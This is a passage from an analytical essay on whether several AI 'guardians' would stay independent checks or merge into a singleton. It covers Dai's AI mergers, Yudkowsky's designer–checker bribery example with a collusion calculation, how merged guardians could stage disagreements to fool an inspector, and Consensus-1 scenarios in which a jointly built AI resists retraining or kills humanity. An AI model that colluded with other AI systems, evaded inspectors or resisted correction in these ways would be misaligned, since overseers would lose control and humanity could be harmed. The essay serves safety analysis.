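Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that an agent can take the gains without filling the gaps in its preferences. Such an agent compares whole plans instead of single steps, and never chooses a plan when it prefers another available one. Suppose a country with spot checks could switch to a central site and from there to monitoring. Guardians who follow this rule make both switches because they all prefer monitoring to spot checks, and they don't have to decide how good a central site is. Petersen compares an agent with gaps to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. He also proves that when an agent faces choices it had not foreseen, the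 rule can close some gaps but never all of them.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only means the gaps are closed at the beginning, when the agent picks its plan. For a single agent, I think the objection depends on what one means by a preference, but it is stronger for a committee. A single agent can pick arbitrarily between two acceptable plans, but if C favours one and A and B favour the other, the guardians have to bargain or draw lots again.

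The calculation of gains also omits the protection that the guardians' vetoes provide. The charter requires all three to consent so that one honest guardian can stop two corrupted ones. If A and B go wrong, C can't use any veto it has signed away. This loss is small if the contract covers only a choice between tolerably safe regimes. If it covers every protective action, the guardians have replaced three separate judgements with one plan, and none of them will stop an error in it.

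### How much agency a singleton needs

The guardians come closest to meeting List's three conditions for being one agent when they vote honestly on premises and act on what follows. Majority voting on every question fails when the questions are logically connected in certain ways. Requiring unanimity produces an agent with consistent opinions it can act on, but few of them, because it has none where its members disagree. Contracts made in advance would make this agent more decisive and, in the limit, a single maximiser. Being a maximiser is a stricter standard than List's, which requires goals but not a complete ranking of outcomes.

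Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires less than either. He allows that a universal moral code could be a singleton, even though its followers need not form any joint judgements. List might well class those followers with the cooperating villagers, who remain separate agents. The guardians could therefore be a singleton without being a group agent, and a gap in their preferences does not by itself prevent them from being one.

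Whether a gap matters depends on what happens when the guardians disagree. If they can't choose between monitoring and a central site, a country keeps whichever it already has, and either may contain the viruses. If a virus has escaped and they can't choose between two ways of stopping it, nothing is done to stop it. The charter could prescribe an emergency response that starts automatically and continues until all three guardians agree on another, but one corrupted guardian could then keep a harmful response going.

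## AI systems that merge their goals

Guardians that give up some of their vetoes by contract are still separate machines with separate goals. Some writers on AI expect capable systems to go further, either by adopting one compromise goal or by handing everything they own to a new system that pursues it. If these writers are right, a federation of AI systems may be only a step toward a single system, and its members might complete the change without any outsider noticing.

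### Trading or merging

In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but incur more agency costs, which arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests at the company's expense.

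Two AI systems have the same choice, but Dai thought that merging might suit them much better. They could build a third system to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. (A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system wants more.) The new system would have no private interests, so it would create no lasting agency costs. The two original systems would need to check its goal only once, while building it. Dai considered this much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

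Minds that can't merge in this way might instead rewrite themselves so that each maximises the combined function. They would need a way to verify that the others had done the same, such as a trusted third party. Dai noticed that this process might stop at two groups, just short of a singleton, because no third party would be left to verify the last merger. Among the three guardians, C could verify a merger of A and B, but nobody could then verify a merger between the pair and C.

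In 2019 Dai drew two consequences from the idea that AIs will coordinate easily. First, robots that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on those laws lasting. Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live under such laws among far more capable robots, much as retirees live in a foreign country. Second, a corrigible AI system, which allows people to shut it down or change how it works, seemingly can't merge with one that isn't corrigible, since their successor would have to both accept and refuse correction. If merging is a large advantage, corrigible systems will lose ground to the others. That would be a problem for a federation whose builders insist on an off switch for each guardian.

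### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied similar reasoning to the hope that AI systems will keep one another in check. His 2022 essay, later revised as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 34, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different utility functions, plus humanity. He thinks the twenty would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity. Humans couldn't join the agreement because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't tell which promises it will keep.

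In point 35, Yudkowsky expects that playing AIs off against each other will stop working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. He writes that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and another checks the designs for danger. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. Even without knowing the checker's goal, the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve a design that will destroy humanity.

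MIRI's essay also describes a version that requires no unusual decision theory. The designer hides the code of a new superintelligence in its design, and a superhuman checker can see that this superintelligence would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. This resembles Dai's jointly owned successor, except that one system writes it and the other only approves it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, rival AIs design such a successor together and call it Consensus-1.

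A rough calculation shows when the bribe would work. Let the whole universe be worth 1 to the checker, and let honest service be worth x. If the checker thinks that the designer will keep its promise with probability q, and that it will get nothing otherwise, it gains by colluding when

q/2 > x.

A paperclip maximiser that expects a thousandth of the universe from honest service should collude if q is above 0.002, so it hardly needs to verify anything. If the checker shares humanity's values, honest service is worth far more to it, and once x exceeds one half, it should refuse half the universe even if the promise is certain to be kept. The example is a strong argument against relying on misaligned systems to police each other, but it doesn't show that an aligned checker would collude. It also ignores the possibility that a third system catches the two colluding, which would lower the value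 of the bribe unless the third system also wanted a share.

### What the merged system would maximise

Dai's weighted average has a well-known justification in economics. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Each member ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The group does the same, and everyone assigns the same probabilities. The last condition is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group. For the three guardians, the group's utility must then be

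U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃,

where U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the utilities of A, B and C, and the w's are fixed weights.

With two members, a graph can show where the weights come from. Each plan the merged system might follow is a point, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The system can also choose between plans by lottery, which gives it every point on the line between them, so the available points form a region without dents. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better for one member without being worse for the other. Such plans lie on the upper right edge of the region. Through any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that has the whole region on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights. The plan at that point maximises the weighted sum of the two expected utilities, though other plans may tie with it.

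The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that serving the first member and ignoring the second is also Pareto optimal, though no two nations would agree to it. Each member would want at least what it could get by walking away, and so has a reason to exaggerate how much that is. Critics of Harsanyi's theorem have also long objected, as Lasse Mononen explains in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, that one can't separate a member's weight from the scale of its utility. Multiplying A's utility numbers by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the merged system's behavior unchanged. Equal weights are therefore fair only if the guardians have already agreed how to compare a point of A's utility with a point of B's.

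### When the partners disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result does not hold if the members have different beliefs. Critch shows this with two people who disagree about what colour a cake will appear to the robot that divides it for them. The same numbers can be used for two guardians, A and B, who are about to merge and will have one spare data centre to divide tomorrow. Each values half of it at 20, all of it at 30 and none of it at 0. Neither cares about the weather itself, but A puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.1.

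| Policy of the merged system | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Split the centre evenly | 20 | 20 |
| Give it all to A | 30 | 0 |
| Give it all to A if it rains, and to B if it doesn't | 27 | 27 |

Both guardians prefer the third policy to an even split because it is a bet on the weather that each expects to win. But a system with fixed weights that makes its decision tomorrow would never choose this policy. Under equal weights, an even split scores 20 and giving everything to one guardian scores 15, whether or not it rains. If A's weight is above two thirds, A gets everything in any weather, and the same is true for B. If A's weight is exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, but one guardian still expects at most 20 however the system breaks the tie.

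Critch proved what a Pareto optimal system must do instead. It has to judge how well an action serves each member by that member's own beliefs, and it has to multiply each member's weight by the probability that the member gave to what the system then observed. With equal weights at the start, rain changes them as follows:

- A: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- B: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

The weights are now 9 to 1, or 0.9 and 0.1 when scaled to add up to 1, so giving the data centre to A scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to B scores 3. If the guardians make the same forecasts for a second day and it rains again, the ratio becomes 81 to 1. If the second day is dry, it returns to 1 to 1. If they had agreed about the weather, the ratio would have stayed the same, and the result would match Harsanyi's.

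In Critch's proof, good forecasting earns a member more influence over the system's goals because the members are required to take every mutually attractive bet. The proof assumes that each member knows what the others believe and has decided not to change its mind. If B has seen evidence that A hasn't, A may want to adjust its forecast, and might even concede some weight to B in exchange for the information.

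This shift of weight could be dangerous for people. Suppose that only C cares about humanity, and that C is the worst forecaster of the three. After three surprises of the kind above, C's weight has fallen from equal to A's to 1/729 of it. The merged system then gives almost no priority to protecting humanity, although nothing has malfunctioned and C agreed to the terms.

The losing side would want to withdraw. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) suggest that contracts which settle bets openly might be easier to negotiate, provided that the parties remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. Unlike companies that share a security system, an AI that has handed all its assets to a successor can't stop cooperating if it dislikes how it is treated. This makes the merger more stable but also removes C's last protection.

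### Merging into an "irrational" system

Two months after proposing the idea, Dai (2008) found in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two AIs which follow standard decision theory may be willing to merge only into an AI that doesn't follow it. In one of his examples, an AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and nothing otherwise. A second AI has the same goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both would fail if, for instance, they fought a destructive war or each converted half the universe.

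Suppose a merged system could make enough paperclips with probability 0.8 or enough staples with probability 0.7. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities, it makes paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge, but it would agree to a system that tosses a fair coin to decide which goal to pursue. The coin toss gives the paperclip AI a 0.4 chance of success and the staple AI a 0.35 chance, which may be much better for both than war. But these chances sum to only 0.75, so the merged system would have to prefer the coin toss to making paperclips, which scores 0.8. Standard decision theory rules this out, because the value of a gamble between two outcomes is an average of their values and so can never exceed both.

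Adjusting the weights doesn't rescue the standard theory. With a weight of 7/15 on paperclips and 8/15 on staples, the two goals score the same, so the system could toss a coin to choose between them, but it would have no reason to follow the result. If it learned that paperclips had become slightly easier to make, it would choose paperclips every time. Critch describes a general version of this problem, in which the weights narrow the choice to a set of equally good policies but don't select the particular compromise the members agreed on.

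The two AIs could also toss the coin first and then build a system that pursues the winner's goal. That system would fit the standard theory, but the loser would have to help build it after losing. So the AIs need something that binds them before the toss, perhaps a machine that tosses the coin and follows the result whatever it learns later. Dai concluded that the standard theory describes the decisions of individuals and needs extending for AIs that represent the interests and beliefs of groups.

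### Whether the result is one agency

A system that maximises a weighted sum is a single decision-maker even on the narrow reading of Bostrom's definition, and it remains one if the weights shift. Critch's proof treats the merged policy as the best solution to a single decision problem, in which a hidden coin has determined both how the world works and whose goal is right to pursue. As the system gets more evidence, it becomes more confident about how the coin landed. Critch calls the coin a fiction, but it lets one treat the partners' beliefs and goals as those of a single agent whose values seem to change as it learns.

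Dai's coin-tossing system breaks the rules of expected utility, but it still has beliefs and goals and acts on them, which is all List requires of an agent. Its strange preference for lotteries doesn't make it two agents, just as it wouldn't make a person two agents. So it is clearer that one agency decides at the top in a completed merger than under the charter.

The other questions have less definite answers. The original members can't rebel if they have given up everything, but one of them might have hidden a copy of itself, and the merged system could also have outside rivals. Merging doesn't widen the system's control. If A, B and C control only the world's DNA-synthesis machines, so will their successor. The biggest change is in the effect of a single fault. The members examine the successor only once, while building it, so an error in the compromise goal or in their examination could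 corrupt everything it does. C's veto is also gone, so nobody with a separate goal remains inside the system to object.

### How easy merging would be

Whatever goals today's AI systems have are spread through large neural networks, not written as an explicit utility function that someone could copy out and average. Critics have said that the idea of AIs merging their utility functions therefore makes hardly more sense than the idea of people merging theirs. Dai replied that AIs could merge without writing their goals down as a formula, by isolating the parts of their networks that encode their goals and training a successor on a weighted average of the outputs. If some systems had goals too entangled to isolate, others with separable goals might be nearly as intelligent and could outcompete them by merging.

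This reply is plausible if many kinds of AI compete for a long time. It's weaker for three guardians that exist today or next year, since nobody knows how to find such a part in a current system. The partners would also need to look inside the networks to set the weights, because raw outputs on different scales can't be compared. Engineers already merge language models by combining their numerical parameters, but this doesn't require the original models to agree on a compromise between their goals.

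Dai has also pointed out that AIs don't need utility functions to negotiate about jointly building a successor with compromise values. One critic compared this to raising children, who inherit some of their outlook from both parents. Dai answered that people generally hand their resources to their children as late as possible, while merging AIs would transfer theirs to the successor as soon as possible, so coordination is probably not the main reason people have children.

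Verification is a more serious obstacle. An AI can show its code to another, but it may choose what to show, and a neural network's parameters don't reveal its goals as a short program might. A critic compared AIs reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Dai's original argument partly avoids this problem, because the partners need to verify only the new system. But building a neural network doesn't tell the builder what its goals are, and MIRI's own list includes the complaint that people have no idea what is going on inside such networks. Superintelligences may do better, but they'd be examining a successor that might be more complex than they are. Each partner must also check that the other hasn't held back assets or copies, and software that can copy itself to another computer is harder to punish than a person with one body.

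Experiments with simple programs have had mixed results. In open-source games, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A 2013 tournament used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both lose if both defect. Analysing the opponent's code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models can now write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it strategically, which suggests that AIs are getting better at reading each other's plans. However, the rules of these games guarantee that the submitted program is the one that runs. Two guardians would have no such guarantee, and getting one is a large part of the problem.

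Even partners who trust each other have to divide the gains, but Dai thinks enforcing the agreement is usually harder. Suppose two countries both know that the stronger would win a war with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives the stronger country the same odds. But if the stronger country loses the roll, it can attack anyway, which raises the weaker country's chance of being conquered to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The weaker country would therefore refuse the die unless the stronger one were bound to accept the result. Merging would bind it, if the two could finish merging before either had a chance to cheat.

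*Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* quotes Hanson calling it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into a single system to defeat checks based on competition. Other critics expect the ability to coordinate to improve gradually. They think power would also concentrate gradually, so people would notice the harm before it became extreme and could then pull back. They also expect people to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans, which would leave the problem of perfect coordination to our smarter descendants.

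Dai's general answer is that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution could, and that some of these minds will be much better at coordinating than people are. Dai expects designers to look for this ability because it brings a competitive advantage. In response to the objection that selfish agents prefer to enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing, Dai said that the relevant kind of cooperation comes with a mechanism that keeps it mutual. Dai's 2025 list of open problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes high coordination ability and the concentration of resources and power that could follow.

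Recent experiments support the idea that the mechanism matters more than intelligence alone. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language-model agents in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, under mechanisms such as reputation, third-party mediators and binding contracts. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, *CoopEval* found that stronger reasoners defect more readily when they play only once. If that pattern holds for more capable systems, we shouldn't expect guardians to cooperate just because they are intelligent. But Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, found that agents in a game of bargaining and navigation could do better with contracts they negotiated themselves than with ordinary trading. Some of these contracts compiled into computer code, while others were in ordinary language and needed interpretation.

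None of these agents merged. A contract that covers one game is much less than a permanent change of goals, and the experimenters provided the means of enforcing it. The experiments do make it hard to argue that AI systems can't bind themselves to one another at all. People also have less time than the gradual view suggests, because a federation can stop working as a set of checks before its members coordinate perfectly. Two guardians that can make one secret bargain about one dangerous action may be enough.

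### Checks that only look separate

Suppose A and B secretly adopt the same compromise goal but keep their own hardware, names and votes. The charter still lists three guardians, and an inspector would still find three machines from three organisations. C still has its veto, but A and B can disarm C on a false charge, and B's support for A's accusation would look like independent confirmation.

The loss is also large if the merged guardians mean well but sometimes make mistakes. If each guardian independently misses a harmful plan one time in ten, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If A and B merge and judge no better than either did alone, the figure rises to one in a hundred. If all three merge, it rises to one in ten. A successor with the combined knowledge of all three might be a better judge than any one of them, but it would have to miss only one harmful plan in a thousand to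 match the three separate guardians.

Voting records might not reveal the merger. Guardians with separate goals will often agree when the evidence is clear, and merged guardians can stage disagreements over matters they don't care about. An inspector could look for cases in which A's and B's original goals would favour different actions, and check whether the two still vote differently. This would catch a careless pair, but a pair that recognised the test could each vote as its original goal would have required, and act on the merged goal only in decisions that mattered.

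A charter could prohibit mergers, but a ban that only the guardians enforce relies on them to report deals that benefit them. Making merging difficult would be more useful, for example by having each builder control its guardian's hardware and any change to the guardian's program. Dai regards the inability to merge as a competitive handicap for corrigible systems, but here it would be a reason to use them as guardians. Two guardians could still cooperate secretly without changing their programs, and the federation would be at a disadvantage against any outside systems that were free to merge.

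## Consensus-1: a treaty carried out by a jointly designed AI

A, B and C have so far had to carry out their own charter, but they could instead build a fourth system to do it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive, describes a system of this kind, called Consensus-1. The story has two endings, one in which the leading American AI company keeps racing against China and one in which it slows down. In both, the American and Chinese AI systems end their rivalry by designing Consensus-1 together. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reuses the idea with three AI systems.

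*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but its forecasters compare guessing the strategy of superhuman AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The stories are more useful as thought experiments than as forecasts, because they include practical details about chips, inspections and timing that theoretical work on merging AI systems leaves out.

### The same device in three stories

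In the race ending, the American system Agent-5 and the Chinese system DeepCent-2 are both misaligned. By 2029 both countries have armed heavily, and neither AI wants to fight the other. The AIs propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Publicly, Consensus-1 is meant to want America, China and everyone else to flourish, and each country swaps its old AI for the new one under international monitoring. Its actual goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs, and it "has no rival". In 2030 it kills humanity because people are in the way of its factories.

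In the slowdown ending, the American system, Safer-4, is loyal to its overseers, while DeepCent-2 is still misaligned. Safer-4's side is stronger, so their bargain gives Safer-4 most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth, so it lets Safer-4 do almost anything there. Consensus-1 enforces both this bargain and a public peace treaty, and this duty takes priority over any later order or attempt to retrain it. Both countries switch to new chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI. Safer-4's successors keep advising the American government, so Consensus-1 seems to work alongside at least one of its makers instead of absorbing both.

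Three AI systems survive in the 2026 story. Elara-3 is American and aligned. Deep-2 is Chinese and misaligned. Agent-4, also misaligned, is an escaped American system that more than a dozen other countries now run on their own computers. The three systems agree to give Deep-2 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 25 per cent, and Elara-3 25 per cent on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3's side would probably win a war, but Elara-3 accepts this share to avoid the deaths and the risk of losing everything. Consensus-1 enforces the split and a public arms-control treaty.

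### From a specification to a treaty

AI companies already write specifications that list the goals, rules and principles a model should follow, and train their models on them. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that a method for aligning a superintelligence to a specification would also work for a treaty. In their account, the new system could either pursue a compromise between the parties' interests or obey the agreed text. The race ending uses a compromise, which makes Consensus-1 a merger of the kind Dai proposed. The other two stories are closer to the second approach.

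The two designs behave differently in situations the treaty doesn't cover. Suppose the guardians' charter bans engineered viruses and somebody builds a dangerous fungus. A system designed only to enforce the text would do nothing. A system designed to pursue the guardians' compromise goal would probably act, but it would also act in some cases where the guardians would have wanted it to ask them first.

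The reasoning from specification to treaty seems right, but it depends on aligning superintelligences, which nobody knows how to do yet. *AI 2027* says that designing a system like Consensus-1 is impossible today but would be easy once people know how to do this. It also points out that a company can train a model on its specification but can't check whether the training worked.

A treaty also makes mistakes harder to correct. A company that finds a fault in its model can retrain it. Consensus-1 has to resist retraining, because otherwise either country could retrain it to favour that country. But it can only use its own understanding of the treaty to tell a repair from a betrayal, and if that understanding is faulty, it will resist the repair. The parties could allow retraining whenever all of them consent, much as A, B and C can amend their charter together, but a faulty system would still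 have to recognise their consent and submit to it.

### Replacing the old systems step by step

In the slowdown ending, the two countries upgrade their data centres at the same pace and use international monitoring to confirm each other's progress, because neither would switch off its own AI first and trust the other to follow. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why neither would back out partway. If 30 per cent of each country's infrastructure already runs treaty-compliant AI, a country that defects has to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure and all of its adversary's at once.

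Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power, and computing power is a fair measure of strength. At 30 per cent, the defector has 70 units against 130. In the slowdown ending, though, the leading American company has five times the computing power of its Chinese rival. The table adds that case and one in which both countries decide that Consensus-1 is faulty and try to remove it.

| Share replaced in each country | Equal countries, one defects | US five times as strong, US defects | Equal countries unite against Consensus-1 |
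|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 against 100 | 500 against 100 | 200 against 0 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 350 against 250 | 140 against 60 |
| 40% | 60 against 140 | 300 against 300 | 120 against 80 |
| 60% | 40 against 160 | 200 against 400 | 80 against 120 |

If the two countries are equally strong, a defector is outmatched from the first step. If the United States were five times as strong, it could still defect and win when the share is 30 per cent, and would be outmatched only once the share passed 40 per cent. In general, if one country is k times as strong as the other, the share must pass (k − 1)/2k before the stronger country is outmatched. Until then the stronger country could defect and win, so the weaker one should ask it to start first. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest replacing the most important chips early, which would also help.

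The two countries can remove a faulty Consensus-1 together as long as it runs on less than half of the chips. Within a certain range below that limit, neither country can profitably defect, but the two can still jointly reverse their decision. For equal countries the range is 0 to 50 per cent of the chips, but if one country has a fivefold advantage it is only 40 to 50 per cent. In all three stories, Consensus-1's share passes through this range without stopping. Cautious designers could stop at 45 per cent, for example, but that would protect them only against faults that showed by then, and a misaligned system could behave well until it had a majority. In the race ending, Consensus-1 waits until it is very likely to win before it turns on people.

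Both sides would probably also hide some data centres. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this matters less than it seems, because once most of a country's infrastructure runs on the new chips, that infrastructure would have to be used to find the hidden centres. They also expect small hidden centres to fall behind, since AI research depends heavily on computing power, and estimate that a cluster with 5 per cent of the former computing power could do research only about 5 per cent as fast.

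The 2026 story describes a harsher transition. Making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year, so countries use cruder methods to enforce the deal in the meantime. They shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train new models. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared computing power below 5 per cent of the total. The economy suffers so badly that some people discuss leaving the treaty. Inspectors later get tamper-resistant devices that can confirm what a server is doing, and the first new chips arrive in the spring.

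Steven, the story's main author, admits that the treaty could plausibly have collapsed, and wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the upheaval and the grand treaty that follows a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar events happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. So the treaty's success in the story is little evidence that a real one would hold.

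### Whether Consensus-1 is a singleton

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | 2026 story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one agency deciding at the top? | Yes | Yes, on treaty matters | Yes, on treaty matters |
| Can it defeat any challenge? | Yes | Yes, once it runs on most chips | Yes on Earth, unclear in space |
| Does it control its domain? | Yes | As far as the treaty reaches | As far as the treaty reaches |
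| Which single fault would defeat the whole? | A wrong goal | A wrong goal or a bad treaty | A wrong goal or a bad treaty |

The race ending is the easiest case. Consensus-1 has replaced the two AIs that designed it, so it is a singleton even if a singleton must have a single decision-maker. The checks that the two AIs placed on each other disappeared when they were replaced.

In the slowdown ending, a committee of officials and executives commands Safer-4, and countries later join a world government under American control. These bodies decide most things, but if one of their orders conflicts with the treaty, Consensus-1 follows the treaty, so nobody has authority over Consensus-1 on matters the treaty covers.

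The 2026 story looks most like a federation, since three AI systems keep separate goals and territories under an agreement. However, Consensus-1 enforces the agreement, not the three systems themselves. Steven compares Consensus-1 to a government that people obey so that their neighbours can't steal from them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* called Consensus-1 "the Earth-ruling superintelligence" and expected it to use a robotic police force. Bostrom allows a singleton to limit itself to enforcing certain treaty rules, which describes Consensus-1 well.

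Members of a federation can check each other while they are roughly equal in strength, but these three systems expected to become unequal, so they had a reason to want an enforcer. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had already cooperated for months without one because neither could seize power alone. That would not have worked for the wider deal, since Elara-3 might soon have become strong enough to get rid of the other two.

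Consensus-1 is less secure in space. Agent-4 and Deep-2 will own three quarters of space, and the same reader expected them to build their own chip factories there. If those factories could make chips that run any program, Consensus-1 might eventually run on a small minority of all chips. To prevent this, it would have to supervise industry throughout their territories, a much larger job than guarding the borders between them.

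The three stories that use this device are also not independent findings, since Steven took the idea from *AI 2027*. Steven had first tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. Steven was unsure whether this reflected something real or only a lack of imagination.

### What has to be right

An enforcer would solve some of the charter's problems for A, B and C. It could act as soon as the charter's conditions were met, so one silent guardian could no longer block a rescue. A and B could not disarm C on a false charge unless they also deceived the enforcer. But because the enforcer would act for all three, the unanimity rule would protect against a corrupted guardian only while the guardians were designing the enforcer.

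The terms of the treaty have to be right, because Consensus-1 will enforce bad terms as faithfully as good ones. In the 2026 story, it does exactly what its makers intended, and humanity still permanently loses three quarters of space. Many of the leaders who accepted the treaty thought it was much narrower than it was. The Chinese government, for example, falls after Deep-2 gives it up as part of the deal.

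The goals of the AI that enforces a treaty have to match the treaty's terms. The three AIs that build Consensus-1 are far better engineers than any human, yet they are only "fairly certain" that it will respect their deal. It does, but they find this out only after it is running on most of the world's AI chips, when there is little more they can do. In the race ending, by contrast, Consensus-1 has the goals its makers wanted, and the disaster happens because nobody who cared about people helped choose those goals.

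The chips must run only what the treaty allows. If a country could alter them to run its old AI, it could take back its infrastructure without a fight. If both countries used the same chip design, a flaw in it would affect all the chips at once, which is known as a common-cause failure.

Finally, each party must be able to verify what the others are doing. In *AI 2027*, the two governments consider and then drop an earlier deal that would have sealed each chip in a box with a monitor to check that the chip complied with the agreed rules. Both countries would have helped design the devices and supervise their installation, and inspectors would have looked for tampering.

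If each of these four things independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 81 per cent. If the chips or the verification fail, the parties return to their old rivalry, perhaps with one of them ahead. Wrong terms or goals are more serious, because good chips and good verification then stop anyone from escaping the result. This danger is greater if the treaty is permanent.

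Building three enforcers instead of one may not restore the lost protection, because the three would need rules for what to do when they disagreed, and somebody would have to carry out those rules.

### Whether rival AIs could build it

In a reply to *AI 2027*, a reader called Gatlen doubted that the two AIs could make Consensus-1. A model's values seem to be fused with its whole architecture, Gatlen argued, so there may be no practical way to extract them from two models and put a combination into a third. Gatlen guessed, from intuition alone, that Agent-5 had a 90.1 per cent chance of needing more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99 per cent accuracy. By then a more capable AI might have appeared, or human overseers might have become suspicious.

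Gatlen also asked how a weaker system could check the work of a stronger one. If Agent-5 is far more capable than the Chinese system, the Chinese system can't tell whether the successor they design together is honest. Economists call this a lemon problem, after the slang for a bad used car. A buyer who can't recognise a lemon offers a low price for any car. Similarly, the Chinese system would want a larger share to make up for the risk, and Agent-5 might refuse.

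The objection about extracting values is strong against a successor that pursues a compromise goal but weaker against one that enforces the text of a treaty, because the parties can write "half of space belongs to Deep-2" without knowing what Deep-2 will do there. In both designs, the weaker party has difficulty checking a stronger partner's work.

Gatlen proposed a lottery as an alternative. Suppose that if the two AIs fought, there would be a 50 per cent chance that both were destroyed, a 40 per cent chance that Agent-5 won, and a 10 per cent chance that the Chinese system won. In the lottery, Agent-5 would have an 80 per cent chance of surviving and the Chinese system a 20 per cent chance, and the loser would be deleted. Each would be twice as likely to survive as in a fight, and they would not have to combine their values.

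Gatlen conceded that this contract also lacks an enforcer. An AI that loses the draw and complies is certain to be deleted. If it fights instead, Agent-5 has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding deletion, and the Chinese system has a 10 per cent chance. Whichever loses will therefore fight, so without enforcement the draw changes nothing. Dai's two countries, which considered rolling a die instead of going to war, had the same problem. Even if the draw worked, it would leave one AI with its original goals and no other system to check it.

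Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend Consensus-1. They write that the slowdown ending relies on luck and optimistic assumptions about alignment. In *AI 2040*, their group, the AI Futures Project, instead recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would advance gradually under a verified slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that there would be no global regulator, and that each government would oversee its own country's firms and let everyone else check on them. It reports that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even under this plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly proposes limits on AI training that governments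 would verify by tracking chips.

These plans also depend on good terms and reliable verification, but not on giving an AI enforcer the right goals, because governments enforce the agreement. That makes a bad agreement easier to correct, but it also lets a government abandon a good one.

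## Proposals to keep many AI systems in balance without a ruler

Consensus-1 and the treaties between governments rely on someone to enforce an agreement. Other writers want no one in charge, so that a singleton never forms. Their proposals range from a few rules that every AI system would follow to threats of sabotage between rival states.

### A few fixed rules

The most optimistic case comes from *Gaming the Future*, an online book from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies. Its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, starts from the idea that civilisation is already a superintelligence. It solves problems that none of its members could solve alone, and it serves human interests fairly well because people increasingly deal with each other voluntarily. People could extend civilisation's rules to AI systems with all sorts of goals instead of replacing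 it with one machine. To get more resources, an AI would have to trade for them. Nobody would have to choose a purpose for the whole system or check that every AI had good values.

One model for this is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the program at the core of a computer that controls which other programs can use which memory and devices. seL4 contains nothing specific to accounting or flight control. It applies simple rules to requests and leaves specialised tasks to other programs. The chapter also draws on constitutional checks, above all those of the United States, where institutions are meant to obstruct one another. It recommends designing the system to avoid the worst outcomes, even if that makes it slower.

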